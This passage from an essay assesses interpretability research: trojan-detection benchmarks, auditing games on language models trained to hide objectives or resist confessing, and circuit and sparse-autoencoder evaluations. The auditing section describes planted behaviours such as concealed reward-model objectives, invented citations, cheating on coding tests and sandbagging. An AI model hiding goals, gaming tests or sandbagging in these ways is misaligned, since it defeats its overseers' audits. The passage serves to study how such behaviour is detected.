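Finding a trojan is a more practical test because it is a kind of debugging. The person who planted the trojan knows exactly what triggers it, which is rarely true of a natural bug. Casper told Filan that trojans also closely resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until something triggers bad behaviour that ordinary training and tests would never reveal.

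In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four were triggered by patches. For example, a smiley face pasted onto the picture made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by styles, such as redrawing the whole picture with the texture of elephant skin. The last four were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The researchers planted each trojan by altering or relabelling at most about one in 1,500 training images.

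They tested nine feature-synthesis methods, seven existing and two new. These methods generate images that push the network towards a chosen answer, such as "cicada", in the hope that the trigger will show up in them, though one of the new methods searches for suitable natural images instead. Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and they kept the 10 that scored best on the method's own objective. They then showed these to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

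Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time, while the best single method averaged 49%. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. If everyone either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. People who saw all nine sets of images did better overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method was useful for the style trojans.

Getting fewer than half the answers right is a poor result on a multiple-choice test. Someone debugging a real model would have no list of options, and might not know that "cicada" was the answer to investigate. But the test showed that some methods worked better than others, which a gallery of good examples would not have done. Some versions of feature visualisation were close to useless.

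The benchmark is weaker evidence about circuits than its place in this debate suggests, because none of the nine methods it tests traces how a network computes its answer. Two of them visualise neurons inside the network, and these helped people less than visualising the output neuron for the target category. Casper and colleagues think this is because networks usually recognise a feature through patterns across many neurons, so pictures of single neurons include a lot of distractions. That is a reason to worry about explanations based on single neurons, but a good circuit would include more than one.

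They also tested 16 feature attribution tools on images that already contained the trigger. Most of the tools still struggled to pick it out better than an edge detector.

A public competition followed. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that an entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record on the original 12 trojans. The style trojans remained unsolved. Entrants could also try to identify four secret trojans by any means they liked, knowing only the network and the wrong answer that each trojan produced:

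| Entry | Secret trojans identified |
|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 |

This was much better than 49%, and nobody had a list of options. All four secret triggers were ordinary objects, though, and none were styles. The two entries that found all four also compared the trojaned network with a clean one, an advantage real auditors usually lack. Angus Nicolson, for example, looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary network trained on the same kind of photographs.

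Without a comparison like that, it's easy to find something true but irrelevant. Nguyen guessed "barrel" for the trojan that made the network answer "drum", and "boxing gloves" for the one that made it answer "punching bag". The real triggers were a carrot and a potted plant. The network probably does associate drums with barrels and punching bags with boxing gloves, but those associations are a normal result of learning what the objects look like.

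### Auditing games

Researchers have since applied this kind of test to language models. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another group tries to discover it.

The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever its reward model (the automated judge that scores answers during training) would score highly, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective.

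*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders were only one of several auditing techniques in the game, so this doesn't clearly count as three wins for interpretability. To measure what the autoencoders added, the same team would have to try the same problem with and without them, which is impossible because people can't forget the answer once they know it. A result from four teams and one model would also be weak evidence either way.

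Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by replacing the people with an AI agent, which starts afresh each time. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained the behaviour into half of the models with example conversations and into the other half with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with 10 guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

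With nothing but the ability to chat to the model, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows what happened overall when it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
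| Honesty steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools don't look inside the model. They came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering, which acts on the model's internals, made the agent worse. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

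Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model, though they did help with some behaviours. One example is a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, with the weaker method used to prevent it from confessing. When the agent could only chat with the model, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. But text completion and prefilling each found it in 15. The model was also one of 12 that the team had used while developing the tools, so it isn't a clean example of the autoencoder working on a new problem.

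In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the sparse autoencoder. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the low scores partly reflect its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may get more out of the same tools.

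The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of discouraging confession, the tools that work on internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the same tools did worse than ordinary chat, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. A team that tested only the easiest kind of model would have concluded that these tools help.

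These results don't show that looking inside a model is always worse than talking to it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

All of these tests assume that a tool that finds planted flaws will also find flaws that arise in ordinary training, but planted flaws may be easier to find. Casper and colleagues warned in their benchmark paper that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer, so finding them may be much easier than debugging a real network. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of what it represents. A flaw that emerged gradually might be more spread out.

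Szablewski and colleagues, including Heimersheim, tested whether how well interpretability tools work depends on the way a behaviour was planted in a model. They planted behaviours using different training methods and compared the tools on each version. In most cases, the most and least interpretable versions differed a lot. Overall, the tools were much less successful than earlier work would suggest. There was no simple way to correct for the training method, because a method that made one behaviour easier to find didn't consistently do so for other behaviours, tools or models.

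It would help to know whether a model with a planted behaviour is otherwise normal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should show the behaviour reliably and stay about as capable as the model it came from. Its table of earlier work also tracks whether each model's reasoning and internal activity still look natural. Of the five measurements in that table, the model with the hidden objective is credited only with the one for how often it showed the planted behaviour.

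The best evidence that planted and natural behaviours differ comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which did not plant any behaviours. The researchers ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for odd responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses.

One of the oddities was a mistake about computer code. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, received a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b, the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. So the model had been relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

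Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. They asked another AI model to predict the answers, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of three interpretability tools. The tools were a sparse autoencoder and two models trained to describe internal activity, or answer questions about it, in plain language. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

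They suggest this is because a planted behaviour tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active inside the model but appear nowhere in the prompt. The randomNum case has no such concept to find. The misleading names are already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to learn that they caused the error. The tools nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected them. One of the plain-language tools explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where it was true.

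This makes it hard to treat success in an auditing game as evidence about natural behaviour. The comparison isn't perfect, because the task changed along with the type of behaviour. An auditor has to think of the right hypothesis, while the predictor in this experiment is given one to judge. A tool could be good for finding hypotheses but useless for judging them.

Circuit analysis also wasn't included. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor to read the model's activity but not to change it, since changing it would come close to running the experiment and looking up the answer. That ruled out activation patching, the main way circuit researchers establish causes. Karvonen and colleagues say that finding the missing connections may require access to a model's weights or circuits. A defender could still argue that circuits provide what the other tools lack, but would need evidence for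 it.

When flaws are planted for a test, the researchers who solve the problems don't choose them, but the people who set them still face a version of the streetlight problem, because they need flaws they can plant, describe and score. Casper and colleagues picked the target categories of their trojans at random, but they chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench each fit into a sentence, and they more or less have to, because otherwise nobody could check whether the auditor's guess was right. Such a test would never include a harmful tendency that came from many small influences and had no short description.

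Casper's ugly rule is an exception. The network learned something other than the rule he planted, so his rule could not be used to check the explanation. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to show that they were right by experimenting on the network, as they would with a flaw that nobody had planted.

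## What happens on prompts and behaviours outside the original selection

If the streetlight critics are right, explanations should get worse as researchers move away from the cases they originally chose. Several teams have gone beyond those cases, some by adding a few words to a familiar prompt and others by studying a harder behaviour in a much larger model. Most of the detailed attempts date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field, so they show how older methods performed on older models. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers more models and more kinds of prompt.

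### One prompt at a time

The 87% faithfulness score for the Mary and John circuit compares two averages. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also checked individual prompts and found that the circuit matches the full model on average but not on many of them.

Invented numbers show how both can be true. The scores here are logit differences between "Mary" and "John":

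| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 200% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1,000% |
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.15 | 90% |

The circuit recovers 90% of the model's average score, but it doesn't come close to the model's score on any of the four prompts. It scores far too low on two and too high on the other two, and the errors mostly cancel in the average.

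Calculating a percentage for each of the four prompts and then averaging gives a very different answer, 323%. The full model prefers "Mary" by only 0.2 on the last prompt, and dividing by such a small number turns almost any score into a huge percentage. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher figures for the real circuit when they averaged percentages, and a few prompts came out at tens of thousands of percent. Such percentages can come from small errors. On the last invented prompt, the circuit is off by 1.8, less than on any of the others.

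Scores varied widely even among the middle half of the prompts, with an interquartile range of as much as 50 percentage points. They were also higher when the sentence named John before Mary.

Part of the problem comes from how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, which fits the original description better, the median score rose well above 100%.

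Miller and colleagues then showed, on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, that the right circuit can depend on the ablation. In one model, an attention head uses only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zeroing the connection into that head destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Swapping in activity from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with one kind of ablation but scored the results against a reference circuit based on the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, three automatic search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly.

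A defender can therefore attribute some apparent failures to vague questions, but that doesn't explain the variation between individual prompts, which appeared even when the ablation method stayed the same.

### Mentioning Mary again

The algorithm attributed to the circuit drops the name that appears twice and outputs the other, so it should fail when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues showed that the full model does worse on such prompts, but they didn't run the circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 prompts with an extra sentence, such as "Mary was happy", and another 200 with a second extra sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench".

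| Mentions of Mary before the blank | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Instead of failing, the circuit beat the model it was supposed to explain. A faithful copy would have got worse along with the model.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path through the heads that detect repeated names, because no other word mattered much on the original sentences. The new sentences also repeat "Mary", but the test overwrites every path outside the circuit, so those heads receive no information about it. They can detect only the repeated "John", which is always the wrong answer. One of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention about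 equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The team then repeated the original search on the new prompts to see how the full model handles them. The same 26 heads mattered, and no others had a large enough effect to add. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" to the original 110 let the circuit recover 77% of the model's score. For three mentions, 20 more connections brought it to 78%.

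Nainani and colleagues say the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", and they are right about the heads. Someone who had studied only the original sentences would have correctly guessed which parts of GPT-2 small handle the longer ones. But they would have overestimated how well the model does, and they could not have learned from the algorithm how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues partly explain this choice. They found that the model does better when the sentence names Mary first, and that one of the previous token heads favours whichever name comes first.

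The behaviour in this case wasn't especially hard to explain. The original prompts were too narrow to reveal the missing connections, and the test hid the problem, but the explanation needed only a small repair once somebody found the gap. It's still a bit worrying that three extra words were enough to make the best-known explanation in the field fail.

### Circuits from different tasks

A circuit that explains how a model does a task should recur across examples of that task and matter more to it than to other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included identifying indirect objects, addition, and the school science questions used in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

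For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automatic method scored every part of the model, and Li and Subramani kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that made the cut in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons:

| Parts used | Typical share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed rather than another task's |
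|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. A second scoring method gave the same pattern, with a specificity gap of 5.4 points for the coarse circuits. The indirect object task was an odd exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

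This makes it harder to use the reappearance of the same parts as evidence that an explanation has carried over. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 medium reuses 78% of the heads from its indirect object task in a task about coloured objects, which suggested that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that a model might need those parts for nearly everything. This objection applies less to Nainani and colleagues' result, because they kept their prompts within one task and traced what particular heads did.

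This result applies only to a limited extent to circuits like the one for Mary and John. In one of the Llama models, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, and 14 of those were whole MLP layers. Removing a whole MLP layer can easily damage unrelated tasks, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their circuit. Li and Subramani also didn't work out by hand what most of the parts do.

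The choice of method also had a large effect. The two scoring methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, where 0 means no parts in common and 1 means identical. One of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. So a circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task it supposedly explains.

Li and Subramani also offer a more favourable reading, in which models learn general-purpose parts and reuse them for many tasks. If so, the overlap would be a real property of language models and might partly explain why they generalise. But we would still learn little about any one task from a list of important parts.

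Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a smaller test of how far an effect generalises. The test built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three small models who killed the father of the film's main character, then replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a simpler question, who the main character is. Across 32 questions of this kind, the models switched to the answer to the simpler question 28 times.

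The same 12 neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the question. On different questions, the typical effect shrank to 5–12% of its original size. Even on the original question, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 17 of the 28 successful cases.

Good transfer can be misleading too. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that helped a model answer questions about capital cities, and they had nearly the same effect on new questions. But swapping their activity between questions changed almost nothing. The neurons seem to provide a roughly constant signal that the model needs but that carries no information about the city. Yavuz describes the work as pilot-scale, and his models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The swap is still a useful control, because comparing with random neurons would not have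 exposed the problem.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Chinchilla, the model in Hendrycks and Hiscott's example, is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how it answers multiple-choice exam questions. This was a much bigger step than adding a sentence about Mary, and probably the most ambitious test of the methods on a large model at the time.

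The team still simplified the problem in several ways. They wanted an algorithmic task, like those on which circuit analysis had already worked, but one that only a large model could do. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the full-sized model was right 68% of the time. The team used six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find. They also left out how the model knows the answer and studied only how it comes to output "C" once it has worked out that the third option is right.

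The team was fairly successful at finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in answering multiple-choice questions. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct effect favouring the right letter. When the team copied the activity of those 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. They included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it into the answer. Other heads seemed to supply the information about which option was right.

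The information these heads use was harder to identify. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads look for something like "the third item in a list". They compressed the signals the heads use to find the letter to three dimensions, which didn't reduce performance on ordinary questions. They then tested the guess by altering the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

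So the heads appear to use a general representation of position in a list, mixed with something specific to A, B, C and D. The team wrote short pseudocode for what the heads do, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. They also couldn't explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller overall effects. They only partly traced the circuit's earlier stages, and called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

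I think this study supports the critics more than the defenders. Defenders can fairly say that the standard techniques ran on a model of this size and found a small set of parts that matter, which wasn't obvious before 2023. But the team had picked the algorithmic half of the task and the topics where the model was strongest, and after months of work they had only partly explained a few heads. More effort would presumably have filled in the earlier stages. It's less clear that it would have produced a neat description of the letter heads, which the team had already found and studied closely.

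### Which sport an athlete plays

Lieberum and colleagues left out how a model retrieves what it knows. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Fact Finding*, another Google DeepMind project, by asking how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Sharkey and colleagues cite this work as an example of the field having less success when it moves to more arbitrary circuits.

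The team picked the behaviour partly because they expected it to be difficult. They said almost all existing work took advantage of circuits with only a few parts. Circuits spread over many parts are common, they said, "especially in non-cherry picked settings", but nobody really knew how to handle them. Few researchers have looked so deliberately for a case outside the streetlight. The team did keep the details simple, using 1,500 athletes, three sports, and sport names of one token each.

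They explained the outline of the process well:

1. The first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname.
2. Five MLP layers turn the combined name into information about the person.
3. Later attention heads extract the sport and pass it to the output.

After the five MLP layers, a linear classifier could identify an athlete's sport from the model's activations. The team could remove most of the early part of the model and still identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

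But they couldn't say how the five layers do the lookup. One idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, and the remaining layers store a sport for each code. If so, a classifier should do no better than chance on the scrambled codes. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through all the layers. This ruled out the clean version of the idea, but the team found a messier version very hard to prove or disprove. They essentially gave up after six or seven person-months.

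Nanda and colleagues think factual recall is hard to interpret mostly because of the behaviour itself. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to store each fact separately. A lookup table may lack the intermediate steps that a researcher can look for in an algorithm such as the one for modular addition, and training could fit the table to the data in countless messy ways. As evidence, the team trained tiny networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and found them no easier to interpret. The transformer in Casper's challenge had also mostly memorised its examples.

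This explanation is plausible, but a failed search can't prove there was nothing to find. The team says it is nowhere near ruling out a better approach. They also acknowledge that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what the neurons do in five layers of about 10,000 each. They didn't try sparse autoencoders, which were new at the time, and doubted that these would explain how the weights do the lookup.

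They propose treating the lookup as a black box and studying what later layers do with the facts. One reader similarly hoped that interesting reasoning wouldn't depend much on memorisation that nobody can interpret. This approach seems fine for facts about athletes, but it would be less comfortable if a model had memorised a list of phrases that trigger bad behaviour, because the black box might then contain what an auditor most needs to find.

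Nanda and colleagues count the result as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model, rather than using the black box to explain it away. They say that failing at one task should make people more pessimistic about the next. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and said they had helped move him away from ambitious versions of the field.

Varying the prompts complicated even the more successful part of the account. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer. They also found that the heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt calls for a different fact about the athlete. A researcher who tested only prompts about sport could easily have concluded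 that these heads were responding to the question.

### Attribution graphs and the one-in-four estimate

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that researchers can apply to any prompt without first guessing the algorithm the model uses, as earlier circuit searches had usually required. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's MLP layers using learned features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder to make a "replacement model", and run it on a prompt with the attention patterns frozen. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which shows the steps between one prompt and one output.

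A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Changing the language is a bigger departure from the original prompt than "Mary was happy", and the explanation still seems to hold.

The Anthropic researchers also said that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the examples in the paper were the successes. Showing only successes does much less harm when researchers say so and estimate how often they failed. A reader who sees 10 good examples can assume that about 30 others didn't work out.

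The estimate of a quarter depends on the researchers' own judgment of what counted as satisfying, and they said the rate was difficult to quantify precisely. Their prompts were also not a random sample of what people ask Claude. The rate for ordinary use would be lower if they mostly tried prompts they expected to work, and could be higher if they were drawn to strange or difficult ones. Even a satisfying insight into a prompt does not completely explain what the model did with it.

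At least some of the failures come from the method. The graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they can't show why a head attended where it did. For many prompts that is the main thing to explain, and Anthropic's researchers have said that leaving it out makes the graphs useless in those cases. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, the central step is to turn the name movers' attention away from "John", so a graph that took this attention pattern as given would leave out most of the explanation.

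The researchers have since extended the method to trace which features cause a head to attend to a particular place, and shown that it fills the gap in several examples. Defenders can say this is the process they promised, in which people try a method on harder cases, find where it fails and fix it. The extension should raise the success rate, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a new rate in 2025 or 2026. Goodfire also used an attribution graph to find its 18 *Lion King* neurons, so people are still using the approach on newer models. But this was again a single example, and Yavuz notes that the public write-up doesn't say how Goodfire chose the number of neurons.

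## Whether the methods help with safety work better than simpler tools

An explanation can be correct, and even hold up on new prompts, without helping anyone make a model safer. A method meets Casper's engineering standard if it does some practical job better than the tools people would otherwise use. If the relevance claim is right, methods that researchers developed on sentences about Mary and John should mostly fail to meet that standard on safety tasks.

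### Why the baseline matters

In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues reduced gender bias in a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. They used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to find the gender information the classifier had learned to rely on, then removed it. Deleting gendered words from the biographies is simpler and also works well.

The task was easier than it looked, so the original success is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders, and one fewer task seems to need them. A similar problem applies to the model that Marks and colleagues later trained to conceal an objective. Google DeepMind points out that the auditors had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy text search.

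A new method also has to be compared with the best simple alternative. Suppose it sorts requests into dangerous and harmless with 80% accuracy. That looks excellent if guessing gets 50%, and good if a list of banned words gets 65%. But if a simple classifier gets 95%, nobody should use the new method on its own. It could still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the classifier, because a team could then combine the two.

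### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

After its year of work on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. The team wanted a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which autoencoders might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

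The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a score, high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The alternative was to pass the activity through a sparse autoencoder first and classify requests using only one or a few of the resulting features.

The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

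They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

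On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could do well on familiar prompts but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

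Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. When the team trained an ordinary linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. The team also suggests that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoder's features may capture quirks of the data just as well as they capture the real signal.

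The autoencoders did help with checking the data. Only the harmless set of training prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated it from the other set seemed to detect question marks. The team used this finding to correct the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers can also spot such flaws by looking at the texts on which a linear probe is most active.

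Kantamneni's team compared autoencoder probes with ordinary ones across many datasets, focusing on difficult conditions where they expected autoencoders to help. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets. But adding them to a combination of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone, so their mistakes didn't seem to differ from those of ordinary methods in a useful way.

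In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they really wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues had likewise picked a task they thought would suit autoencoders. Any streetlight selection in these studies favoured the autoencoders, which makes the negative results more convincing.

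Comparisons on other tasks mostly agree. Smith and colleagues cite negative results on detecting deception, making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and steering, the last from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues found, using their benchmark MIB, that sparse autoencoder features were no better than a model's raw dimensions for locating the information the model uses.

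Autoencoders have done better than simpler tools in a few cases. A team at Anthropic found that they had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Google DeepMind mentions another study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English. Smith and colleagues think most of the successes come from niche or contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, where the concept is simple enough for an autoencoder to capture.

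*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason the features that autoencoders find are so often disappointing. In a test on artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activity, but an autoencoder can evidently do that fairly well while missing nearly all of the true features.

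### Using circuits to change a model

Those comparisons concern learned features, whereas most case studies try to find circuits. A circuit should at least identify which parts of a model matter for a task, which could help someone compress or fine-tune the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, as part of a wider audit of whether circuits are useful in practice. They used CircuitKIT, their software for finding and applying circuits. Compression and fine-tuning are not safety work in themselves, but safety teams also need to know which parts of a model they can change without breaking it.

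In one test, the team removed the 30% of Llama 3.2 3B that each method rated least important. They measured the pruned model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. The original model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.

| How the team chose what to remove | Type of method | Share of original accuracy kept | Perplexity afterwards |
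|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Ordinary | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random choice | Control | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude | Ordinary | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Ordinary | 50.1% | 13,000 |

The best circuit method did far better than random choice and came close to the best ordinary method, Taylor, which estimates how much the model's error would grow without each part. But the worst circuit method did no better than random choice on accuracy. Its accuracy was roughly 38%, about half the original and worse than tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions. Even the best circuit method left the model's perplexity 14 times higher than before, so it preserved this one task while considerably damaging everything else the model could do.

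Here, choosing the method with the most faithful circuit would have been a mistake. Across 10 methods, those that scored higher on faithfulness under patching tended to keep less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). On other tasks in the audit the correlation changed sign, so a high faithfulness score doesn't reliably predict either good or poor accuracy after pruning.

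CD-T also shows that a faithfulness score can reveal little about a circuit. In a separate test on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness, but its 15 top-ranked parts included none of the 15 heads that the team took from Wang and colleagues' circuit for comparison.

Using circuits to choose which part of a model to fine-tune made no difference on average. Seth and colleagues trained Llama on 500 BoolQ questions while allowing only 30% of the model to change, either the 30% that a circuit method ranked most important or a random 30%. The best circuit method reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for its random control, a difference of nine questions out of 300. Over 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference was almost exactly zero.

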